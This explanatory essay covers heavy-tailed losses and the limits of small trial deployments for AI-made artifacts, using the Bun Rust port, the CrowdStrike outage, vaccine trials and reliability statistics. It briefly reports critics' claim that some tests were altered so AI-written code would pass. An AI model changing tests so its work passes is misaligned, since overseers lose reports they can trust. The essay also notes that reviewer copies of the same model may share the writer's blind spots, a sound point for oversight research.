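# Heavy-tailed stakes and the limits of learning from small deployments

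## What is a small deployment of an AI-made artifact supposed to show?

A small deployment, or trial, is a limited use of something new, meant to show whether it is safe before people use it everywhere. Software companies send an update to a few machines first. Drug developers give a new compound to a few dozen volunteers long before any pharmacy sells it. The same practice now applies to AI-made artifacts, which are things that AI systems produce and people then run, build, release or carry out, such as programs, molecules, organisms or business plans.

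When nobody can judge an artifact by reading it, the obvious substitute is to try it on a small scale, and for most artifacts this works well. It works less well when losses are heavy-tailed, which means roughly that enormous losses are rare but much more common than the ordinary losses would suggest. Even after many successful trials, we may know little about the worst such an artifact can do. If the worst is bad enough, even a small trial may be too risky to run.

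### Why reading the artifact is often not enough

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people cannot check the output of a very capable AI by inspecting it. An AI that is better than people in some domain considers options they never look at, so they cannot go through the possibilities one by one. The consequences of its output also depend on the real world, which people only partly understand. And if the AI achieves something people could not have achieved themselves, it must be relying on at least one fact they do not know, so their own knowledge is not enough to work out everything that will follow. Yudkowsky gives the example of people in the thirteenth century who receive the full design for an air conditioner. They could not explain why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics that nobody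 had discovered.

The argument is stronger for some artifacts than for others. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, however strange the proof is, because its correctness depends only on what is written. A molecule's safety depends on how the human body responds to it. Yudkowsky is also writing about AI much smarter than people, and how far his points apply to weaker systems is open to dispute.

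One reply is that the medieval onlookers could switch on the air conditioner and feel the air. Engineers routinely give this answer for ordinary artifacts. Yudkowsky does not accept it as a general answer, because he thinks that with a dangerous enough AI people must succeed on the "first critical try".

An artifact can also be too long for a person to review carefully. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month, and the AI company Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. In May 2026 its founder, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate all of it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and that the work took 11 days from start to merge, with Sumner as the only engineer, supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once. The change added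 about a million lines. Just reading them, at one line a second for eight hours a day, would take 35 days, without any time to think about them.

This is a milder problem than Yudkowsky's. Sumner maintains that anyone who understands the old code understands the new, and he read much of the two side by side, but he relied mostly on other checks. He tried the process on three files before starting it on all 1,448. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume it was wrong. Bun also had a test suite that works whatever language Bun is written in, with over a million individual checks on each main platform. By Bun's count, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first full run, and eventually reached zero. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. According to Techzine's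 *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics complained that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, which could be true even if nobody skipped or deleted any.

Sumner was not willing to release the new code just because it had passed the tests. On 14 May he merged it into the main version of the project, and users could then install it as a "canary", an experimental build for people who accept some risk. Prisma, which hosts other firms' software, tried the canary on faults that it had struggled with in the old version, then put the canary into production. From 17 June Anthropic shipped the Rust version inside its programming tool, Claude Code. The developer Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed this by searching the program file on his own computer, and judged that the new version was running on millions of devices, a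 large number for a trial. A sceptic, Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, pointed out on 27 July that there was still no official release, and that the backlog of changes proposed by the project's bot had nearly doubled in eighteen days, from 1,277 to 2,475. *Bun 1.4*, by jarred, ciro and colleagues (2026), announced the stable version on 20 August, after 98 days of trials for code that had taken 11 days to produce.

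### Trial and revert

Written out as a procedure, the method goes like this:

1. Choose a small fraction of the eventual users, machines, patients or fields, and deploy the artifact only there.
2. Fix a watching time, and decide what to measure during it.
3. Write down a stopping rule in advance, that is, the observation that will end the trial.
4. If that observation comes, withdraw the artifact and put things back as they were.
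5. If the watching time passes without it, deploy to a larger fraction and watch again, until everyone has the artifact.

These steps suit artifacts made by AI systems because nobody following them needs to understand why the artifact works. A trial with no failures puts an upper bound on how often the artifact fails, and the bound is high if the trial was short. Justifying full deployment from that bound takes four assumptions.

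The trial has to resemble full deployment. By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions in Bun, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust version. All have since been fixed. One came from a placeholder value that the port had left in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272. Small projects never get near that limit, so a trial on them would have missed the bug. Bun crashed on some real projects that did reach it.

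Whoever bears the loss must also be able to bear the trial's worst possible outcome. If the worst a program can do is crash the machine it runs on, testing it on one machine in a thousand makes the worst case a thousand times smaller. But if the artifact is an organism that reproduces, the worst case may be nearly as bad for a small release as for a large one.

A small deployment also can reveal a harm only if it shows up while someone is watching. The last Zig version of Bun leaked about 3 megabytes of memory each time a program called its build function. Nobody would notice after ten builds. After 2,000, the process was holding 6,745 megabytes, and a server that ran long enough would run out of memory.

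People also have to be able to undo the harm, which withdrawing the artifact may not do. Removing a faulty program, for example, does not restore the records it erased. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and so far untested method for deciding when to deploy AI systems, therefore rates any irreversible consequence as high, whatever its severity, and does not lower the rating if a safeguard exists.

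Two of these conditions are in tension. A trial with more users, whose habits are more varied, resembles full deployment more closely, but it also puts more at stake.

### Failure rate, severity and the tail

The failure rate is the probability that one use of the artifact goes wrong at all. Severity is the size of the loss, given that something has gone wrong. The failure rate times the average severity gives the expected loss, which is the average loss per use. Srivastava puts a further factor in the middle, the chance that a failure gets past the safeguards and harms somebody:

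expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

The shorter version gives the same result if harmless failures count as losses of zero. Either way, the formula is true by definition and can't be used to forecast anything without evidence for each factor.

Suppose a program fails once in 1,000 uses. Of every 1,000 failures, 999 cost $100 each and one costs $10 million. The average failure then costs about $10,100, and the expected loss is about $10.10 per use. If a company runs a trial of 10,000 uses, it will probably see around ten failures at $100 each, or ten cents per use, because the chance of seeing the $10 million failure is only about one percent. The company would have measured the failure rate correctly but underestimated the expected loss by a factor of about 100.

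The $10 million loss lies in the tail, the far end of the distribution, where losses are large and rare. In an exponential tail, each extra million dollars of loss cuts the probability by the same factor. A tail is heavy if the probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so losses far larger than any on record remain plausible.

Ruin is a loss that leaves whoever bears it unable to continue, recover or try again. The $10 million failure would mean a bad year for a company with $50 million in the bank but ruin for one with $5 million, even though the program, the failure rate and the expected loss are the same for both.

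### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The clearest case for trial and revert comes from a company that skipped it, though no AI wrote the artifact. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, it sent customers a small configuration file describing new attack techniques, and Windows machines that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but airlines stopped flying, and TechTarget also reported disruption at healthcare organisations and government agencies.

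CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of file, which listed 21 input fields, and the software on the customer's machine, which supplied 20. The mismatch was harmless as long as the 21st field held a wildcard, which accepts any value, because the software then did not need to read the 21st input. The company's tests all used a wildcard in that field, as did four earlier items of the same type, which were released in March and April and worked as expected. One of the July items required a specific value instead, so the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

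CrowdStrike cited those earlier successes as one reason for trusting the new file. They were deployments to real customers, but they provided no evidence about the 21st field because none of them had used it.

The company released new versions of the software itself in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It skipped these safeguards for the attack descriptions, which had to go out quickly to keep up with attackers. Every eligible machine online that morning could therefore receive the file within the same 78 minutes.

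A first stage would almost certainly have caught the fault, because machines crashed at the next notification from Windows about communication between programs, not after weeks of use. If the company had begun with one machine in a thousand and stopped there, the fault would have crashed about 8,500 machines instead of 8.5 million. A crashed computer also did not spread the fault to others.

Undoing the harm took longer than withdrawing the file. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes how the affected machines went into reboot loops. GeekWire reported that the published remedy was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the faulty file. It took until 29 July, ten days later, for CrowdStrike to count about 99 percent of its Windows installations as back online.

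CrowdStrike then began releasing its attack descriptions in stages, as it already did with its software. A new description goes to canary machines, then to successively wider "rings" of customers. After each stage, the company waits and collects data on the effects, and it rolls the description back if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where they take such updates. CrowdStrike also repaired the miscount, added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list, wrote tests that put a specific value in every field, and hired two outside firms to review the code. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) listed the additional deployment layers as complete by 6 August. These layers have a drawback in a business that depends on speed, because customers in the outer rings go without the description of a new attack while it waits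 in the inner ones.

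## What can a run of trials without failure prove about the failure rate?

Suppose a company tries an AI-made program 1,000 times and it works every time. Its failure rate could be zero, but it could also be one in 10,000, because a program that fails that rarely gets through 1,000 uses without a failure about 90 percent of the time. Clean trials can rule out high failure rates, and a short calculation shows how high a rate must be to be ruled out.

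### The rule of three

Write p for the failure rate and n for the number of trials. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds for the next, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows. Statisticians usually discard every value of p that would have given the clean run a chance below 5 percent. The largest value they keep solves

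(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without failure. For 99 percent confidence instead of 95, the 3 becomes 4.6.

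In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule of three when they read of an operation with no complications, or have not yet had a disaster with it themselves. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above about 6 percent.

The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that uses the rule to assign a frequency to side effects reported only after a drug's release, which can make them look more common than they are. The 95 percent means that if the true rate is above the limit, a run this long without a failure had less than a one in 20 chance of happening. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that this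 particular program's rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what we believed about the program beforehand. The rule covers only how often failures happen, not how severe each one is.

### Cars and aircraft

For many products, people want failure rates far below 0.3 percent. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

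Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with any death rate up to about 210 times the human one. Driving 275 million miles would be enough to show that the cars' death rate is no higher than the human one, but only if they killed no one. If they kill people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20 percent takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than the human one, though whether injuries can be used to predict deaths is a separate question.

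The usual target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. The industry's standard for aircraft software relied on good practice rather than a numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could support such a target. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this meant demanding a very low failure rate and then certifying the software by a method that could not show the rate had been achieved.

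Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also in 1993. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

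Engineers normally repair the faults they find, which improves reliability, but the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones can take very long to find. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment and extended the trend by which the failure rate fell with each repair. They estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair also changes the program and may add a new fault, so strictly the count of trials without failure goes back to zero.

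Testing faster than real time helps a great deal where it is possible. In Butler and Finelli's example, a system receives one input a day, but a tester can run it through an input in a tenth of a second, so meeting the same target takes 1.3 years of testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about whether the simulator is accurate and whether each output was judged correctly. Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since that depends on the system and on how much testing someone can do. Three million runs of a short program, at a tenth of a second each, take three and a half days, but a vaccine can't be tested that quickly.

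### The RotaShield vaccine

RotaShield was a vaccine for infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. It prevented 70 to 90 percent of severe cases in trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it on 31 August 1998. A few vaccinated infants in the trials developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The excess over unvaccinated infants was not statistically significant, and *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* notes that the trials were not designed to assess this risk. Still, the package insert listed the condition, and the national system for reporting vaccine side effects gained a search term for it.

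By 7 July 1999 that system had 15 reports, and vaccination stopped. By the time the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield on 15 October, there were 101 confirmed cases, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. *Rotavirus Vaccines* puts the final estimate of the added risk between one in 4,670 and one in 9,474 vaccinated infants.

If the vaccine causes intussusception in one in 10,000 infants, then by the rule of three a trial would need to vaccinate 30,000 infants to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case it caused. One case would prove very little, because infants also get intussusception without the vaccine. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* gives a background rate of 18 to 56 cases per 100,000 infants a year. Among 30,000 infants followed for a year, doctors would see between 5 and 17 cases without the vaccine, and would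 have to notice about three more. The rule of three therefore underestimates the size of trial needed whenever the harm also has other causes.

The makers of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. According to *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants*, trials of this size should have revealed a risk as large as RotaShield's, and the cases were split evenly between the vaccine and placebo groups. After release, researchers found an added risk of one to two cases per 100,000 infants, as *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* reports. The trials were too small to rule out a risk of that size. Even if 60,000 infants had been vaccinated without a single case, the upper limit on the risk would have been five per 100,000, and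 some of the infants in the trials had received a placebo. The World Health Organization nevertheless recommends both vaccines because rotavirus used to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year.

RotaShield's first year of general use was in effect the first trial large enough to detect the risk. It could serve as a trial because the risk was concentrated between 3 and 14 days after vaccination and somebody was collecting the reports.

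### The chance that the next million uses all succeed

A company about to deploy a program may care less about a limit on p than about whether the next million uses will all go well. Bayesian statistics can answer that question directly, but only from a prior, which is a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the trials. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials it turns into the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, which is concentrated near zero. The chance that N more uses all succeed is (1 − p)^N for a given p, and averaging it over that density gives

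P(next N uses all succeed) = (n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

With N = 1 this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. After 1,000 trials without failure, the next use has a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding, but the next million uses have a 0.1 percent chance of all succeeding. That chance is 50 percent for the next 1,001 uses, so a failure-free run gives about even odds of another failure-free run of the same length. Littlewood and Strigini derived the same result for running time, that a program which has run for t hours without failure has a 50 percent chance of running for another t hours without failure.

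The 0.1 percent is not a sensible forecast for most real programs. A uniform prior implies even odds that the program fails more than half the time, which nobody believes of software that its makers are ready to try on customers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice when there are no failures to learn from. The disagreement can be very large:

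| Belief before the trials | Chance that the next million uses all succeed, after 1,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally likely | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance | 3% |
| 1% chance that the program is perfect; otherwise every rate is equally likely | 91% |
| 1% chance that the program is perfect; otherwise it fails once in 100,000 uses | 1% |

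The last two rows start from the same small chance that the program is perfect. In the third row, most imperfect programs would fail often, so passing 1,000 trials is strong evidence that the program is perfect. In the fourth, an imperfect program passes 1,000 trials 99 percent of the time, so we learn almost nothing from them, yet such a program will almost certainly fail at least once in the next million uses.

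For more demanding targets, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million. In their most favourable example, the observer had to give it a 46 percent chance before the test began.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor who cannot defend an exact prior use the parts they can defend. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as a specific probability that the program has no faults, and the method finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the most pessimistic answer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that researchers developed the method partly because it is so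 hard to get a prior from an assessor that captures all of their beliefs and nothing else.

Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that the program is perfect and has no opinion on how often it fails if it isn't. The worst prior puts the remaining 10 percent on a single failure rate, low enough for a faulty program to pass the trials but high enough for it to fail later. After 1,000 clean trials, the chance that the next 1,000 uses all succeed is at least 97 percent, compared with 50 percent under the uniform prior. For the next million uses, the guarantee is only 90 percent, barely above the assessor's initial confidence that the program was perfect, because a faulty program might fail once in 140,000 uses. An assessor who cannot justify any belief about the failure rate, including some chance that it is zero, gets a guarantee of zero, however many trials succeed.

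So the method does address the uniform prior's pessimism, but someone has to supply the 90 percent figure. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice and formal proof are evidence about whether faults exist at all. They also complained that hardly anyone had measured how well these practices work, for example by counting how often a supposedly proved property turns out to be false.

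A track record could help, and it may be the most natural evidence for an AI system that writes many programs. If the last n programs all met the target, the rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too, so eight successes would support the 90 percent. But each of the eight must be known to have met the target, and if the target is very demanding, showing this takes the same enormous amount of use again. The new program must also resemble the old ones, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. If a company replaces the AI model that writes the programs, it is hard to say how much of the old record still counts.

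*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects more broadly that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Pessimistic figures can lead to bad decisions when used in further calculations. A regulator who assumed the worst about each vaccine but estimated the danger of the disease fairly would reject some vaccines that save lives. This objection seems right for harms that a society can absorb, but less persuasive when a single failure would be ruinous.

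Researchers have applied the method to self-driving cars and, in 2020, to a binary classifier, a program that sorts inputs into two classes. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. Their examples are of safety-critical software, and they do not discuss AI systems or the artifacts those systems produce.

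### Correlated trials

The rule of three and the table of priors both assume that trials are independent. Copies of one program often break this assumption. If 1,000 identical copies receive the same input in the same state, they all succeed or all fail, so they count as one trial.

By the same reasoning, the four configuration files that CrowdStrike released without trouble before the July crash count as four trials, however many machines loaded them. Four clean files give an upper limit of 53 percent on the chance that the next file of that kind is faulty. (The shortcut 3/n does not work for so small a number, but the exact equation does.)

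Most trials partly repeat earlier ones. Suppose 20 customers each use a company's program 50 times, for 1,000 uses without a failure. If failures are independent from one use to the next, the limit on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. If they depend entirely on how each customer has set up the program, there have effectively been only 20 trials, and the limit is 14 percent. The right limit is probably somewhere in between, but the company can't tell where, because it can't see whether failures cluster until some occur. It would learn more from 20 new customers than from another 1,000 uses by the old ones. It can also extend the conservative method to cover this uncertainty. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) both allow for correlation between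 tests.

Engineers have tried to make failures independent by having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each output. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of this idea, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so where one team goes wrong, another is likely to as well.

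Testing the voting system for a long time does not establish whether its versions fail independently either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely pass without such a failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would calculate that the system was about 300 times safer than it is.

The same problem may affect AI systems that check one another's work. Bun's reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, so mistakes that were easy for the writer to make may also have been easy for the reviewers to miss. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately, and their programs still failed together. Two approvals from copies of one model are therefore probably weaker evidence than two independent approvals, but how much weaker would have to be measured.

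## Why does a low failure rate not bound the expected loss?

Suppose a program earns $1,000 per use but, once in 10,000 uses on average, loses $1 billion. A company that tries it 1,000 times has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. In that case, the company will have earned $1 million and can use the rule of three to conclude, correctly, that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. But the program loses an average of $100,000 per use, a hundred times what it earns.

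A longer trial would probably reveal the failure, but only by letting it happen. The company needs 30,000 uses for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once, and that many uses would on average include three failures and cost $3 billion.

This program doesn't have a heavy tail, since it can lose only one amount. A trial without failures still limits only the failure rate, and the expected loss also depends on the severity. If a trial has some failures, the company can average the losses from them, but how far it can trust that average depends on the tail.

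### Exponential tails and power laws

If losses have an exponential tail and an average of m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = e^(−x/m)

Every additional m divides the probability by about 2.7. In a power law, with s as the smallest loss, the chance is

P(loss > x) = (s/x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index. Doubling the size of the loss divides its probability by 2^α, which is 4 if α is 2 and only about 2.1 if α is 1.1. A lower tail index therefore means a heavier tail. Real losses rarely follow this formula at every size, and the definition in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) requires only that large losses come close to it. The calculations below use the pure formula, known as the Pareto distribution.

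Two programs can have the same average cost per failure, $1 million, while one has an exponential tail and the other has a power-law tail with an index of 1.1. About one failure in 485 million costs more than $20 million in the exponential program, compared with one in 377 in the power-law program. But the power-law program looks safer in a short trial, because half of its failures cost less than about $170,000, compared with $690,000 for the exponential program.

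If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. Suppose we sort losses into bands, from $1 million to $2 million, from $2 million to $4 million, and so on. Losses in each band are twice as large as in the band below and 2^α times as rare, so each band adds 2/2^α times as much to the average as the one before. If α is 2, each band adds half as much as the last, and the total converges quickly. If α is 1.1, each band adds 93 percent as much, so the total is still finite but converges slowly. If α is 1, every band adds the same amount, and if α is below 1, higher bands add more than lower ones, so in both cases the total grows without limit.

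The St. Petersburg paradox is an example with α = 1. A player tosses a coin until it comes up tails and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the average prize, so the average is infinite, but Chen and Wang remark that few people would pay more than $20 to play.

Any actual set of losses has a finite average. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that when the mean is infinite, this average is unstable. It may be small in one set of records and enormous in the next, so neither is a reliable guide to the other. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the average keeps rising. If α is 0.7, collecting ten times as many losses makes the largest about 27 times as large.

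### How much of the expected loss comes from rare events

A company with records of n failures has probably seen few failures, or none, of a kind that makes up less than one in n. For a power law with α above 1, we can work out how much of the expected loss these rare failures account for:

1. One failure in n costs more than s × n^(1/α). This follows from setting the probability above equal to 1/n.
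2. The average of all losses is α/(α − 1) times s. A power law looks the same from any starting point, so the average of the losses above any threshold is α/(α − 1) times that threshold.
3. The rarest 1/n of failures therefore cost n^(1/α) times as much as the average failure. Multiplying by 1/n gives their share of the expected loss, which is n^(−(α − 1)/α).

Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, derive the same formula for quantities such as the share of a country's wealth held by its richest one percent. For an exponential tail, the share is (1 + ln n)/n.

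| Tail | Share of expected loss from the rarest 1 in 1,000 failures | From the rarest 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.8% | 0.0015% |
| Power law, α = 3 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 3% | 0.1% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 53% | 28% |

The table counts failures, not uses. If a program fails once in 1,000 uses, recording 1,000 failures takes about a million uses.

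The table also shows what a company gains by fixing problems as they come up. If it prevents all but the worst 0.1 percent of failures, the failure rate falls by 99.9 percent. The expected loss falls by 99.2 percent with an exponential tail, but by only 47 percent with a tail index of 1.1.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument with an imaginary fire insurer that takes in $2.5 million a month. It faces claims of about $5 million once a year, about $25 million once a decade, and in general N million dollars about once every N^1.5 months. According to the post, the insurer's expected profit is minus infinity, even after it learns to prevent the yearly and ten-yearly fires, so fixing problems as they appear can't deal with a long tail.

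The post's figures don't support this. They imply a tail index of 1.5, for which the average is finite. The post treats 1.5 as the exponent of the probability density, which is one more than the tail index. If the cheapest month costs $1 million, the average month costs $3 million, so the insurer loses an average of half a million dollars a month. A fifth of that $3 million comes from months with claims above $25 million. The first such month takes about ten years to arrive, and until then the insurer would see average claims of about $2.4 million a month and think it was making a small profit. But if it could prevent every month of claims up to $25 million, the remaining months would cost it an average of only $600,000 a month, and it would make a large profit. The post's conclusion is much closer to the truth for a tail index near 1, and correct for one below 1. So we would need to know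 the tail index before relying on repairs.

### Why the average of past losses is usually too low

If the expected loss is finite, the average of a set of recorded losses is an unbiased estimate of it, so the errors cancel out over many such sets. But they cancel because a few large overestimates offset many underestimates. A set of 1,000 failures has a 37 percent chance of containing no loss as large as the top 0.1 percent. If the tail index is 1.1, we should expect the average of a set without such a loss to be about 47 percent of the true average.

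When losses have a tail index α between 1 and 2, the proportion of samples whose average falls below the true mean approaches 1/α as the samples get larger. When α is 1.1, that is 91 percent. The averages of the other 9 percent are too high, some by enough to offset all the underestimates. A company has only one set of records, so it will most likely underestimate its expected loss.

Taleb and Douady simulated a closely related error. At a tail index of 1.1, the largest one percent of values make up 66 percent of the true total. In samples of 1,000 values, the largest one percent made up an average of 41 percent of the sample total, with a median of 37 percent. Even in samples of 100 million values, the average was only 61 percent.

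Taleb and Douady recommend estimating the tail index, α, first and then calculating from the formula, which uses the moderately large losses to allow for the ones that haven't happened yet. This corrects the bias if the losses follow a power law, but the answer is very sensitive to α when α is near 1. The average loss is 6 times the smallest if α is 1.2, 11 times if it is 1.1 and 21 times if it is 1.05. Telling these values of α apart takes a lot of failures, and a trial is supposed to produce very few.

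### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

So far we have assumed that we know the shape of the tail. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no statistic can give an upper limit on the expected loss from the data alone, whatever the tail's shape.

The theorem is about a family of distributions that a statistician considers possible. It assumes that every distribution in the family has a finite mean, that every number is the mean of some distribution in the family, and that any mixture of two members is also a member. Under these assumptions, no test of a claim about the mean is useful, because a test that wrongly rejects a true claim at most 5 percent of the time also rejects a false one at most 5 percent of the time, however false the claim is. Losses can't be negative, so they don't quite fit the second assumption,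 but in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, Chen (2023) sets out to show that data can't provide a useful upper limit on their mean either.

The proof changes the mean in a way that usually leaves the data unchanged. Suppose every use of one program costs exactly $100, and a second program is the same except that one use in a million costs $1 trillion. The second program's expected loss is about $1 million per use, but 1,000 trials of each program will look identical 99.9 percent of the time.

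We can turn this into a proof about upper limits by considering a procedure that takes n recorded losses and returns an upper limit on the expected loss that is correct at least 95 percent of the time for every distribution.

1. Pick any figure B, such as $1 million. For the distribution we start with, let c be the chance that the procedure returns a limit below B.
2. Mix in a tiny chance ε of a loss so huge that the expected loss is now above B.
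3. With probability (1 − ε)^n, none of the n records contains the huge loss, and the procedure behaves as it did before. So it returns a limit below B with probability at least c × (1 − ε)^n. That limit is now wrong.
4. The procedure may be wrong at most 5 percent of the time, so c × (1 − ε)^n is at most 5 percent. We can make ε as small as we like, so c itself is at most 5 percent.

This works for every B, so the procedure must return an infinite limit at least 95 percent of the time, even for the harmless program that always costs $100.

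The proof does not assume a power law. It holds even if every distribution has a largest possible loss, as long as nobody knows in advance how large that loss is. Using the results so far to decide when to stop the trial doesn't help either, because the theorem covers such trials. The theorem also rules out any estimate of the mean with a dependable margin of error.

The theorem doesn't rule out a lower limit on the expected loss, because a loss can't be less than zero. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, develop tests that can show that the mean of such data is above a given figure, without any assumption about the tail. In the simplest case, there is just one recorded loss. If the expected loss were $1 million or less, the chance of a loss of $20 million or more would be at most 5 percent, because a higher chance would be enough to push the average above $1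 million. One loss of $20 million is therefore enough to reject, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that the expected loss is $1 million or less. So a trial can show that an artifact's expected loss is too high, but it can't show that the expected loss is low enough unless somebody supplies an upper limit on the losses. Zhu and Duchi note that a credible limit may be unavailable, particularly when the data are heavy-tailed.

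### What a cap on losses is worth

The natural objection is that no real loss is infinite. A company can lose only what it has, and an epidemic can kill only the people who are alive. If L is the largest possible loss, the expected loss is at most the failure rate times L. After n clean trials the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so

expected loss per use ≤ 3L/n

If the worst a program can do is destroy $1 million worth of records, 1,000 clean trials put its expected loss below $3,000 per use. The program at the start of this section can cause a loss of up to $1 billion, so the same number of clean trials only puts its expected loss below $3 million per use. That limit is correct but well above the true expected loss of $100,000, because 1,000 clean trials still allow for a failure rate of 0.3 percent, 30 times the actual rate. Lowering the limit to $100 would take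 30 million clean trials.

The company can't get L from the trials, because a later loss can exceed the largest one so far. With a tail index of 1.1, a loss that breaks the record is on average 11 times as large as the old record. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) lists possible sources of a cap, including a firm's capital, the maximum claim in a reinsurance contract, the size of a loan and the population of the world. A firm's capital limits what the firm itself can lose, but not the harm to its customers. A reinsurer may have sold many contracts that cover the same hurricane, in which case its cap is the sum of their maximum claims.

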